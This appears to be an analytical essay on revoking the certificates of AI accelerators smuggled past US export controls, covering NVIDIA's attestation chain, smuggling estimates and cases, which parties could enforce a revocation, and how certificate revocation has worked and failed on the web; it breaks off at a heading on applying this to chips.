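# Revoking the identities of diverted AI accelerators, and who must enforce the revocation

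## Chip identities, certificates and diverted accelerators

An AI accelerator, or chip for short, is a processor built for AI work, such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable accelerators to China, but smugglers have still taken a large number of them there. Many of these chips carry a secret key and a certificate from the maker, which together let a chip prove its identity over a network. The maker can revoke that certificate, somewhat as a bank cancels a stolen card, but revoking it doesn't disable the chip itself. A cancelled card stops working only because shops check with the bank before they hand over the goods, and it is much less clear whether anyone makes a similar check on a smuggled chip.

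### From the factory to a signed report

A chip's identity depends on a pair of matched numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature without learning the private key. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, the company fuses a private key called the device identity key into the hardware of each GPU.

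A public key is just a number, so a stranger who receives one can't tell from the key alone whether it belongs to a real NVIDIA chip. A certificate is a small signed file that ties a public key to its owner. It has a serial number and an expiry date, and the party that signs it is the issuer. A device certificate is the maker's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given genuine chip. The issuer's own key also needs vouching for, so certificates come in chains. In an NVIDIA GPU's chain, a "provisioner" authority signs the device certificate. The chain then continues up through a certificate for the chip model to NVIDIA's root certificate, which the company signs itself and everyone else has to take on trust. NVIDIA documents a similar arrangement for its network switch trays, where each manufacturing facility has its own authority to certify the devices it makes.

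The fifth certificate, at the bottom of the chain, is for a second key, called the attestation key. The GPU derives this key each time it starts by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip). The device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and the attestation key signs the chip's reports.

Attestation is the chip's signed report of its identity and state, given in answer to a challenge. The software or service that checks the report is the verifier. With an NVIDIA GPU in a data centre the exchange runs roughly like this, though *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI systems, notes that the order can vary:

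1. The verifier collects the chain, two certificates from the GPU and three from its driver, the software through which a computer operates the chip. It replaces the root certificate with its own local copy, because a tampered driver could supply a false one.
2. It checks the signatures up to the root and asks NVIDIA's status service whether any certificate in the chain has lost its standing.
3. It sends the GPU a fresh random number, known as a nonce. The GPU puts the nonce into its report and signs the whole with the attestation key. A recording of last week's report is useless to a cheat, since it contains last week's number.
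4. It checks the signature on the report, then compares the 64 measurement records inside with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver.
5. It issues a verdict. In NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the format for these verdicts, there is an overall result of true or false, along with the nonce and fields for certificate status and the reason for any revocation.

The relying party is whoever uses this evidence to decide whether to trust or serve the chip. It might be a hospital that wants to process patient records on a rented GPU, which is the kind of customer the system was built for. Attestation is one stage in switching on confidential computing, a mode that keeps data encrypted so that the machine's owner cannot read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the purpose of attestation as letting a remote party verify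 what is running before trusting it. Such a customer wants an accurate result and will not use the GPU if the check fails.

By contrast, the owner of a smuggled chip may have nobody to hide the work from if all of it is their own, and the GPU also runs in an ordinary mode without these protections. Even in confidential mode, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the last step, moving the GPU into its ready state after a successful check, as the user's choice.

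### Revocation, and two ways to learn of it

Revocation is the issuer's published statement that a certificate should no longer be trusted, although it has not expired. An issuer might revoke a certificate because a private key has leaked or because it issued the certificate by mistake. Revocation changes the issuer's records but does not alter the chip. The signature on the old certificate remains mathematically valid, so a checker that doesn't consult the records will keep accepting it.

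There are two standard ways to check whether a certificate has been revoked. A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed file of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, which the issuer republishes at intervals. The checker downloads the whole list and searches it locally, so it can check certificates offline, but its information is only as current as its last download. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the checker sends one certificate's serial number to a server and gets back a short signed answer. This answer is more current, but getting it requires a working connection to the server.

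NVIDIA runs an OCSP service for its device certificates, and NVIDIA's *API Documentation* prints a worked example. The query names a certificate with the serial number 860BEA704EB340D4 and identifies its issuer. The reply gives the status as "good", with a production time of 05:56 GMT on 11 September 2024 and a next update due exactly 24 hours later. (The certificate in the example comes from the authority for NVIDIA's reference values and does not belong to a GPU, but the form of the query is the same.) Three answers are possible:

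- *Good*: the issuer has not revoked the certificate.
- *Revoked*: the issuer has withdrawn it.
- *Unknown*: the server has no information about this certificate, perhaps because some other issuer signed it.

A "good" answer does not show where the chip is or who owns it, and a smuggled chip will keep getting one until someone reports it and has its certificate revoked. The 24-hour window is a smaller weakness, because a checker that stores an answer and reuses it until the next update can go on accepting a chip for up to a day after the revocation.

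Revoking a device certificate affects one chip, while revoking the provisioner's certificate above it would affect every chip whose certificate chain runs through that provisioner, including those held lawfully. For smuggled chips, it therefore makes sense to revoke device certificates, which requires someone to know exactly which chips were smuggled.

### How chips leave the lawful route

A diverted chip is one that has reached a place or user that export rules do not allow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers those rules. Its job is hard partly because NVIDIA's chips reach buyers by several routes. Some customers buy directly from NVIDIA, while others buy from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or through distributors and resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The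 few large distributors usually sell to resellers, which are numerous, small and spread around the world.

A chip may change hands three or four times before anyone switches it on. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026) that each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. He added that the chips mostly come from factories outside the United States, where American investigators have less reach.

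Smuggling methods are often simple. Chinese sellers told reporters that they use overseas shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors in 2026 charged three men connected with Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, was more elaborate. It included non-working replica servers, with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers, set out for inspectors after the real machines had left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

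A key fused into a chip is harder to move to another server than a sticker is. A dummy server could never have answered a cryptographic challenge, which is a good argument for giving chips identities. But the inspectors would have learned from a missing answer only that the real chips were somewhere else.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be even to establish whether chips are missing. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reconstructs the case from press reports. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips between 2023 and November 2025. When NVIDIA audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 but could not locate the other 50,000. NVIDIA later said that visits to further warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them, but did not say how many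 chips those warehouses held. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Megaspeed also rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such remote access was generally legal when Grunewald wrote in November 2026, so a chip could serve a Chinese customer without being diverted.

### How many chips

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. She does not name its source, but the closest match is a model in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The model's median estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Because many of the chips are newer and faster, Epoch AI also gives the total as computing power, equivalent to 660,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips (290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

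Epoch AI's model estimates diversion to China in two ways. The export-side estimate starts with the publicly alleged cases, which total about 157,000 chips, marks that total down for allegations that may be false or overstated, and scales it up for undetected cases. The market-side estimate multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each might handle in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for deals that bypass such sellers. The export-side median is 530,000 H100-equivalents and the market-side median is 700,000, and the final figure blends the two estimates.

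The agreement is encouraging, but the inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI's central guess is that 25% of diverted computing power is discovered, with a range of 10% to 80%. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. If the count of 157,000 known chips is right, the total would be about 314,000 at 50% and about 1.6 million at 90%. Super Micro and Megaspeed also account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in the list of cases, and NVIDIA now says it has found most of the Megaspeed chips. Epoch AI allows for this by letting the Megaspeed figure fall as low as zero.

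Two earlier estimates come out somewhat lower. CNAS covered 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. These are the chip counts as Epoch AI compares them, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Period | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
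| Both years | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its market-side method from CNAS, so the three figures are not independent.

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Gaps like this are common in trade data, and the category includes ordinary servers, so the finding is at most suggestive of smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, claim more strongly, from their firm's data, that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Much of that data is private, so the figure is hard to assess. It seems safe to say that at least 100,000 chips have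 been diverted, and quite possible that the number exceeds a million.

NVIDIA long denied that its chips were being smuggled. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports this as his first public acknowledgement that the company's chips had been smuggled into China. He limited the admission, saying that NVIDIA follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. Asked about his earlier denials, he told senators he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NVIDIA issues the chips' certificates, and it no longer disputes that some of the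 certified chips have been diverted.

Suppose investigators establish that a server has gone to a forbidden buyer and can match its GPUs to their device certificates. NVIDIA marks those certificates as revoked. The GPUs still contain their secret keys, and the server is running in a building whose owner does not want to check anything. What does the revocation change, and who must act for it to have that effect?

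## What revocation does and who can make it count

A smuggled GPU keeps computing after NVIDIA revokes its certificate. The revocation has an effect only if someone other than the GPU's new owner checks for it and denies the GPU something because of it.

### A change to a record

*PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), known as RFC 5280, sets out the standard rules for certificates on the internet. Its revocation procedure involves no contact with the device. The issuer adds a revoked certificate to its certificate revocation list (CRL) at the next scheduled update and keeps it there until after the certificate would have expired. Whoever checks the certificate must then consult a "suitably recent" copy of the list, as defined by local policy.

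NVIDIA's system works the same way in this respect. If a certificate in a GPU's chain has been revoked, NVIDIA's remote attestation service returns an error code and an empty verdict. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using "the current device or software" and get a replacement, but a user who ignores this advice still has a working GPU.

The best evidence that a revoked GPU keeps working is indirect. NVIDIA describes a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels in its Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. The repair changes the measurements in the chip's report. Older drivers don't recognise the new values, so the GPU can fail attestation, but it continues to operate normally. This failure comes from mismatched measurements, not a revocation, but it shows that a GPU can run without passing attestation. According to TweakTown's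 *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, NVIDIA also insists that its chips have no kill switches.

### Disabling, lapse, stolen goods and restricted companies

Revocation is different from disabling a chip, which builds the refusal into the hardware so that no outsider has to enforce it. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026) discusses an earlier proposal called PowerCATS, in which a chip must prove its location through timed signals over the power line. If the proof fails, the chip overwrites one of its own keys and can no longer decrypt the code it needs to start. The drawback is that lawful chips sometimes fail too. If the timing threshold rejects one honest reply in a thousand, a chip that erases its key after a single failure will eventually disable itself wherever it is.

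Rajaraman and colleagues therefore propose letting permission lapse instead. In their design, which they have tested only in simulation, a chip that passes a location check over a private 5G network receives a signed lease with an expiry time. It stops computing when the lease runs out and resumes when it next passes a check. An honest chip that misses a check loses at most one lease period of computing. The verifier flags a chip that misses nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. An honest chip would miss that many by chance in about one in a million windows of 1,000 checks. Unlike a revoked chip, which keeps running if it has no connection, a leased chip stops, so a smuggler gains nothing by cutting the radio link. An expiring software licence works like a lease, but only for the software it covers.

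A list of stolen serial numbers records the numbers on the hardware, whereas the serial number on a CRL belongs to the certificate and is assigned separately by the issuer. An investigator with a photograph of a label would therefore need the maker's records to find the right certificate to revoke. Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors compare the hardware numbers with those reported to BIS, but labels are easy to fake, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case allegedly showed. It may also be hard to establish which chips are missing. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general US record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs, though Data Center Validated End Users, a class of approved data centres, must keep them and report twice a year.

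Finally, governments and makers can restrict companies. The BIS Entity List names parties that need specific licences to receive US goods. NVIDIA has its own list of authorised customers in Asia, which it reportedly cut in July 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). These measures make the next purchase harder, but a company keeps the chips it already has, and a smuggler can set up a new shell company. Revocation has an advantage here because it stays with the chip through any number of owners.

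### A true certificate on a smuggled chip

If somebody extracts the private key from an H100, its certificate becomes misleading, because any machine that holds the key can pass itself off as that H100. A hospital might then send patient records to a computer with none of the protections it expects. The hospital therefore wants to know about the revocation and will refuse the chip in its own interest.

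Suppose instead that the H100 is smuggled to a forbidden buyer with its key still safe inside. The chip is genuine, its reports are accurate, and everything the maker certified about it remains true. If a cloud company later buys the chip and rents it to the hospital, the encryption will protect the records as well as it would on any other H100. Revoking the certificate in this case serves a policy about who should have the chip, and the hospital gains no security by honoring the revocation. Evidence of smuggling is not evidence that the key has leaked. A hostile owner may be more likely to extract the key, but lawful cloud operators also have physical possession of their chips.

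RFC 5280 lets an issuer attach a reason to each revocation, and none of its ten codes plainly means "diverted". Three of them concern leaked keys, one means that a newer certificate has replaced the old one, and one removes an entry from the list. That leaves five candidates:

- *privilegeWithdrawn* is the closest. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules for website certificates, reproduced in *CRL and CRL entry extensions*, it means that the subscriber committed some infraction without compromising the key. (The Forum is a body of certificate issuers and browser makers.) With a GPU, however, the smuggler never subscribed to anything, since the maker certified the chip itself. Microsoft's definition, in the source file *X509RevocationReason.cs*, refers to a privilege contained in the certificate, but a device certificate vouches for a chip without granting it any obvious privilege.
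- *cessationOfOperation* means, for Microsoft, that nobody needs the certificate any more. A smuggled chip is very much in operation.
- *affiliationChanged* suits an employee who has left the organisation that vouched for them. It would suit a chip if the certificate tied it to its lawful owner, but NVIDIA's certificate identifies only the device.
- *certificateHold* marks a temporary suspension and gives no grounds for it.
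- *unspecified* would be accurate but uninformative, and the standard advises issuers to leave out the reason altogether instead of using it.

RFC 5280 lets each issuer choose the reason code for a revocation. Entrust's *Use of CRL Reason Codes Updated* (2023) says this led issuers on the web to use the codes inconsistently, and the CA/Browser Forum eventually had to issue directions. Entrust, itself an issuer, says the codes matter because a browser could use the one for a leaked key to warn its user that an attacker may be using that key.

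A chip maker could avoid the problem by putting leaked keys and smuggled chips on the same list without giving reasons. This could help export enforcement, because a hospital that sees only "revoked" will probably assume the key leaked and refuse to use the chip. But smugglers have diverted at least 100,000 chips, and revoking even a small part of them could easily add more entries than the leaked keys do. Relying parties would learn that a revoked chip is usually safe to use, and some would start overriding the warning, even when a key had leaked. Clouds in countries that object to US export rules might ignore the list entirely. The two grounds for revocation also differ in how they affect earlier reports. RFC 5280 has a field for the date on which a key leaked, because any report signed after that date is suspect, whereas a chip's reports remain reliable after it has been smuggled.

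The standard lets an issuer separate revocations by reason. The issuer may publish compromised keys on one list and all other revocations on another. It may also define a private label for diversion, but must decide whether to mark it as critical. Software that can't process a critical label must not use the list to check any certificate, but it may skip a label that isn't critical. NVIDIA's verdicts already include a field for the revocation reason, so a relying party could refuse every leaked key and apply a separate rule to diverted chips.

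A clear label seems better than a vague one, even though it allows anyone indifferent to export controls to let a smuggled chip through. A vague label would cause extra refusals mainly among customers who use attestation for security, and it would do so by making the warnings they depend on less reliable.

### The record so far

As of early December 2026, no maker is publicly known to have revoked an accelerator's certificate because the chip was diverted. Such a revocation could have gone unnoticed, because NVIDIA's status service answers queries about particular certificates, and an outsider would need to know which certificate to ask about.

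The publicly known responses have taken other forms. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Rajaraman and colleagues describe this case and an earlier one, and note that investigators worked from shipping and payment records months or years after the event. The Earthmade shipments allegedly included RTX 4090 and 5090 graphics cards as well as A100 and H100 accelerators. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's attestation depends on protected modes in its data-centre parts. Revocation may therefore have little effect on the RTX cards, which are consumer products.

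NVIDIA announced anti-smuggling measures on 30 November 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the location and identity of chips. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites and will create a team to test the national security risk of its products and customers. None of these measures involves revoking certificates. NVIDIA may see little to gain from revocation while so few parties would act on it.

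### What a refusal requires

The central argument starts from the premise that revocation hurts a chip's user only when somebody withholds something because of it. There are two apparent exceptions. A revoked chip might sell for less, but only because buyers expect someone to refuse it later. A status query might also help investigators by showing NVIDIA that somebody is checking a particular chip, but NVIDIA receives the same query for an unrevoked chip, so a private watch list would work just as well as revocation.

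The other premise is that a party can refuse a revoked chip only if it meets four conditions:

1. It sees the chip's identity, in a form that the chip's user can't fake.
2. It checks the status of that identity.
3. It holds something that the user needs and can't easily get elsewhere.
4. It is willing to withhold that thing, or somebody obliges it to.

If both premises hold, a revocation has no effect on a user who never has to deal with such a party. A company that trains its own models on smuggled chips in its own building may be in that position, because it is its own relying party and nobody else sees the identities. It might still want attestation for internal security, but it wouldn't necessarily need the maker for that. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open hardware specifications, describes devices to which a tenant can issue its own identity certificates.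 With such devices, the company could check its own certificates without consulting the maker's list.

Such a company may still need outside help, like repairs. But GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found independent shops in China salvaging valuable components from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. If NVIDIA refused to service a revoked chip, it would therefore hurt the company less than one might expect.

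When a smuggled chip is rented out, the tenant can often meet three of the conditions. On a data-centre GPU in confidential mode, the tenant can see the chip's identity and check it, and the owner wants the tenant's money. But a tenant who only wants cheap computing has no reason to check whether the chip was diverted, and doing so would not make their data safer.

Tenants who distrust the hardware's owner can require attestation before their jobs run. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network called Targon, in which a key-release service holds the decryption key for each virtual machine's disk and releases it only after attestation succeeds, so a machine that fails can't start the job. Targon sends evidence to Intel's verification service, which relies on NVIDIA for the status of GPU certificates even when it runs the rest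 of the GPU check locally. If NVIDIA revoked a smuggled chip's certificate, the chip's owner could therefore lose this customer, even if the customer had never considered export controls. The owner could still use the chip or rent it to a less careful tenant.

A cloud company that owns revoked chips can read their identities, check their status and stop renting them out. But it would lose the rent and be left with hardware it had paid for, perhaps in good faith, so someone else would have to give it a reason to refuse them. NVIDIA has some leverage here, because clouds want its next chips and its endorsement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, it requires clouds in the region to join a monitoring programme before they can become official partners. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a server seller with business there, told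 Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. However, Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator installs the reporting software and can also disable or remove it. The pressure will probably work best on companies with a large lawful business to lose, and much less well on a cloud that already gets its chips from smugglers.

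The table applies the four conditions to each candidate enforcer and, for comparison, to the chip's owner. The entries for drivers and licence servers mostly describe what their makers could build.

| Candidate | Sees the identity? | Checks the status? | Holds something needed? | Willing or obliged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner using the chip privately | Yes | Only by choice | No, it would be refusing itself | No |
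| Verifier | Yes, if someone submits a report | Yes, in NVIDIA's usual process | Only a favourable verdict | Yes, but others decide what to do with the verdict |
| Key-release service | Yes, through its verifier | Yes, if its verifier does | The key to a customer's data or job | Usually, to protect the customer |
| GPU driver | It could | No known check at ordinary start-up | Yes, the GPU needs a driver | NVIDIA would have to decide |
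| Licence server | Only if its maker adds this | No known check | Licensed software, if the user needs it | The software's maker would have to decide |
| Cloud that owns the chip | Yes | It could | Access to paying tenants | Not without outside pressure, since it loses revenue |
| Tenant | In confidential mode, often not otherwise | If security matters to them | Rent | For a leaked key, rarely for diversion |
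| Second-hand buyer | If the seller allows a test | They could | The purchase price | If they expect trouble using or reselling the chip |

A key-release service comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but it affects only owners who want customers that insist on attestation. A driver could reach many more smuggled chips, including those that never leave a private building. But for the driver to enforce revocation, NVIDIA would have to add a check that the chip's owner could not simply remove or avoid by keeping an older driver.

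## How revocation fails on the web

Web browsers have dealt with revoked certificates for longer than almost any other software, and for most of that time they have accepted many of them. Some of the causes are specific to the web, but others would apply equally to chips.

### What a browser should do

When somebody opens a secure website, its server sends the browser the site's certificate and the ones above it in the chain. The browser checks the signatures, the dates and the name, and should then find out whether the issuer has revoked anything in the chain. Geoff Huston lists the steps for a CRL in APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article for the Asia-Pacific internet registry:

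1. Find the address of the issuer's CRL, which is printed in the certificate.
2. Download the list.
3. Check the issuer's signature on it.
4. Check that the list is still current.
5. Search it for the certificate's serial number.

A browser has to check for revocation while someone waits for a page to load, and some revocation lists are very long. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the median certificate pointed to a list of 51 KB, but the largest list it found was 76 MB, with over 2.6 million entries. (PKI, or public key infrastructure, is the system of issuers and certificates.) Lists also become outdated. One that Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates, published on 22 April 2026 was valid until 1 May, so a browser could rely on its copy for nine days without learning of a newer revocation.

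An OCSP query avoids the long download but adds its own delay. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, put the median at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL*, a 2012 post on his blog, ImperialViolet. The median in Firefox had fallen to 100 milliseconds by 2025, according to Mozilla's article *CRLite*. The response may also be out of date. Huston reproduces one from 2022 that was valid for seven days.

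OCSP also leaks private information. The issuer learns from each query which site the person at a particular internet address is visiting. Browsers usually send these queries unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read them too.

Sometimes no answer comes back, and the browser must either refuse the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it anyway (soft-fail). Hard-fail would block some legitimate sites. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, often shows a secure login page while blocking every other site, including the OCSP server that could confirm the login page's certificate hasn't been revoked. Hard-fail would also let an attacker take thousands of websites offline by overloading one issuer's OCSP server. This risk is greater because the services are concentrated. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) found that one company, Akamai, delivers 62% of all revocation responses.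 Browsers have therefore mostly chosen soft-fail. Microsoft's Edge has an optional hard-fail setting, described in text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022), and Firefox has a similar one.

### Langley's argument against soft-fail

Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because they work nearly all the time, but an attacker can make them fail when they matter. His *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) goes through the cases. If a thief has stolen the private key of a bank's website and the issuer has revoked the certificate, the thief must still get into the connection between a customer and the bank before using the key against that customer.

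A thief who has stolen a website's private key can impersonate the site by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot near a customer. All the customer's traffic then passes through the hotspot, including the OCSP query the browser sends to check whether the site's certificate has been revoked. The thief drops the query, and a browser that soft-fails accepts the revoked certificate when it gets no answer. A government that controls the cables into its country can do the same to everyone in it.

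Alternatively, the thief might hijack the bank's domain name, sending visitors to the thief's server. The thief can't block OCSP queries from there, but can save a signed "good" answer from before the revocation and send it with the certificate. The browser will accept that answer until it expires some days later, and people usually notice and correct such hijackings sooner. The thief can also get a new certificate, because issuers test whether an applicant controls a site by sending an email or looking for a special page on it, and the thief controls the site for the moment. If the bank gets the new certificate revoked, the thief can go to another issuer.

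Kirk Hall, arguing from the issuers' side, disagreed and asked browser makers to turn soft-fail checks back on. He said that even if 10% of queries went unanswered, browsers would catch revoked certificates in the other 90%. Markham (2017), in *Certificate lifetimes*, answered for Mozilla by quoting Langley's seat-belt analogy. Hall's estimate would be right if queries failed at random, but during an attack the attacker decides which ones fail. Soft-fail reliably catches only honest sites that have forgotten to replace their revoked certificates, which are much less dangerous.

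The software company GRC raised another objection, which Langley paraphrases in ImperialViolet (2014). A user might download a CRL on a safe network and be protected by it later on a hostile one. This could work only if the user already had the right list and it hadn't expired. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 95% of CRLs expired within 24 hours. They preferred hard-fail, partly because it would put pressure on issuers with unreliable servers, and they thought caching could handle the load.

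Langley made an exception for signed programs and documents. An attacker can email someone a malicious program without controlling that person's network, but would need that control to get past a revocation check. Even a soft-fail check therefore makes this attack considerably harder.

### Measurements from 2015 and since

Liu and colleagues published the first full study of how certificate revocation worked in practice, though their findings are now mostly of historical interest. In 74 scans of the internet's older (IPv4) address space between October 2013 and March 2015, they found about 5.1 million valid website certificates. They then downloaded 2,800 certificate revocation lists (CRLs) every day for six months. Issuers had revoked over 8% of the unexpired certificates. Most of the revoked certificates were no longer in use, but servers were still presenting some of them, and these made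 up more than 0.6% of the certificates in active use.

To test whether browsers would detect revoked certificates, the team created its own root certificate, installed it on test machines, and set up 244 test cases with different chains, protocols and failures. It ran these on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser handled every case correctly in its default configuration. Internet Explorer did the most checking, and version 11 even rejected a website's certificate when it couldn't determine its revocation status. Firefox ignored CRLs. No mobile browser rejected a revoked certificate. The Android browsers asked servers to supply the certificate's status but continued connecting even when the response was "revoked".

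The high revocation rate was largely due to Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which might include the private key, so the owners of affected sites needed to replace their certificates and revoke the old ones. *An Internet-wide View on HTTPS Certificate Revocations* (Sosnowski, Zirngibl and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that three weeks later, owners had replaced only about 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked fewer than 13%.

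Those who did revoke found it could be expensive. Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites, revoked all the certificates it managed for its customers. Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that its main issuer's CRL grew from about 22 KB to 4.7 MB in a few days. Browsers downloading the list generated around 40 gigabits per second of extra traffic, which Cloudflare estimated would cost $400,000 a month.

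More recent figures look better. Sosnowski and colleagues scanned the internet weekly from March 2022 to January 2024 and collected 1.1 billion valid certificates, of which issuers revoked about 0.4% at some point. In their scan of late December 2023, about 71,000 of the valid certificates that servers presented, or 0.05%, were already revoked. That is less than a tenth of the 2015 share, but Heartbleed inflated the 2015 figure, and Sosnowski's team could match only 4.5 million of the 42 million serial numbers on the issuers' revocation lists to certificates it had seen.

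### Repairs and their costs

One of several ways engineers have tried to avoid the live query is *stapling*, in which the website's server fetches the OCSP answer in advance and sends it with the certificate. The browser doesn't have to wait for a query, and the issuer doesn't learn who is visiting. But website operators have to switch stapling on and keep it working. In 2015, only about 3% of certificates came exclusively from servers that stapled answers. By the end of 2023, Sosnowski and colleagues received a stapled answer in 44% of their connections with valid certificates, but they couldn't verify the signatures on nearly a quarter of those answers.

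Ordinary stapling doesn't stop a thief, who can leave out the answer showing that the certificate has been revoked. *Must-staple* fixes this with a marker in the certificate that requires a stapled answer, so the browser should treat a missing answer as a failure. A thief could still replay an old "good" answer, but only until it expired. The idea seems sound, but it depended on servers always having a fresh answer and on browsers requiring one, and neither could be relied on.

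For Chrome, Google instead collects revocations from issuers' CRLs, selects some, and pushes the resulting *CRLSet* to every copy of the browser. A pushed list is harder to block than a live query, because an attacker has to block every update from the revocation onwards, not just a query at the moment of the attack. But the CRLSet omits most revocations. In 2015 it had a limit of 250 KB and held 0.35% of the revocations that Liu and colleagues found. By Mozilla's count in 2025, it held about 1%.

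In 2015, Google's selection rule admitted only revocations whose reason code was missing, unspecified or some kind of compromise. It excluded *privilegeWithdrawn*, the code closest to diversion. That makes sense for a browser, whose users are in danger mainly from stolen keys, but a similar filter for diverted chips would drop the revocations that export enforcement needs.

Mozilla's *CRLite* covers far more. It began with Bloom filters, compact tables that never miss a revoked certificate but sometimes wrongly flag a good one. Public logs record nearly every website certificate, so Mozilla can find these errors in advance and encode corrections. The current version uses a more compact structure. Firefox downloads about 300 KB a day, while the full CRLs total about 300 MB. It updates every 12 hours and checks certificates locally, without revealing which sites the user visits. Mozilla enabled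 CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and, in late 2025, prepared to extend it to Android.

CRLite can compress only the revocation data that issuers publish, and many issuers used to publish no complete CRL. From October 2022, Mozilla and Apple required every issuer they trusted to list its CRLs in a common database. An issuer that refused risked having browsers reject all its certificates.

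*Short-lived certificates* largely avoid the need for revocation. If a certificate lasts only a few days, the issuer can just decline to renew it. Langley favoured this approach in 2014. It requires automatic renewal, and if an issuer went down for several days, its customers would go down too. In December 2025 Let's Encrypt announced that it would cut the life of its certificates from 90 days to 45, following new industry-wide rules. Huston doubts that this helps much, since attackers now do their damage in minutes.

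The web is phasing out OCSP. Let's Encrypt turned off its service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason and the cost of running the service as another. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Google's certificate issuer, Google Trust Services, postponed its own OCSP shutdown to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025). The web is returning to revocation lists, now in compressed form, while NVIDIA still relies on OCSP for its chips.

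In 2026, browsers seem to catch many revoked certificates, but a site owner still can't rely on them to do so. In April Huston obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt, revoked it within a few hours, and confirmed that it was on the issuer's CRL. Two days later Firefox, Chrome and Safari all still accepted it. Huston tested only one certificate, which may have been too new for CRLite, since CRLite only covers certificates that Mozilla has already collected from the public logs. Sosnowski and colleagues found that all three browsers detected the revocation on some sites whose servers stapled "revoked" responses.

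### Applying this to chips

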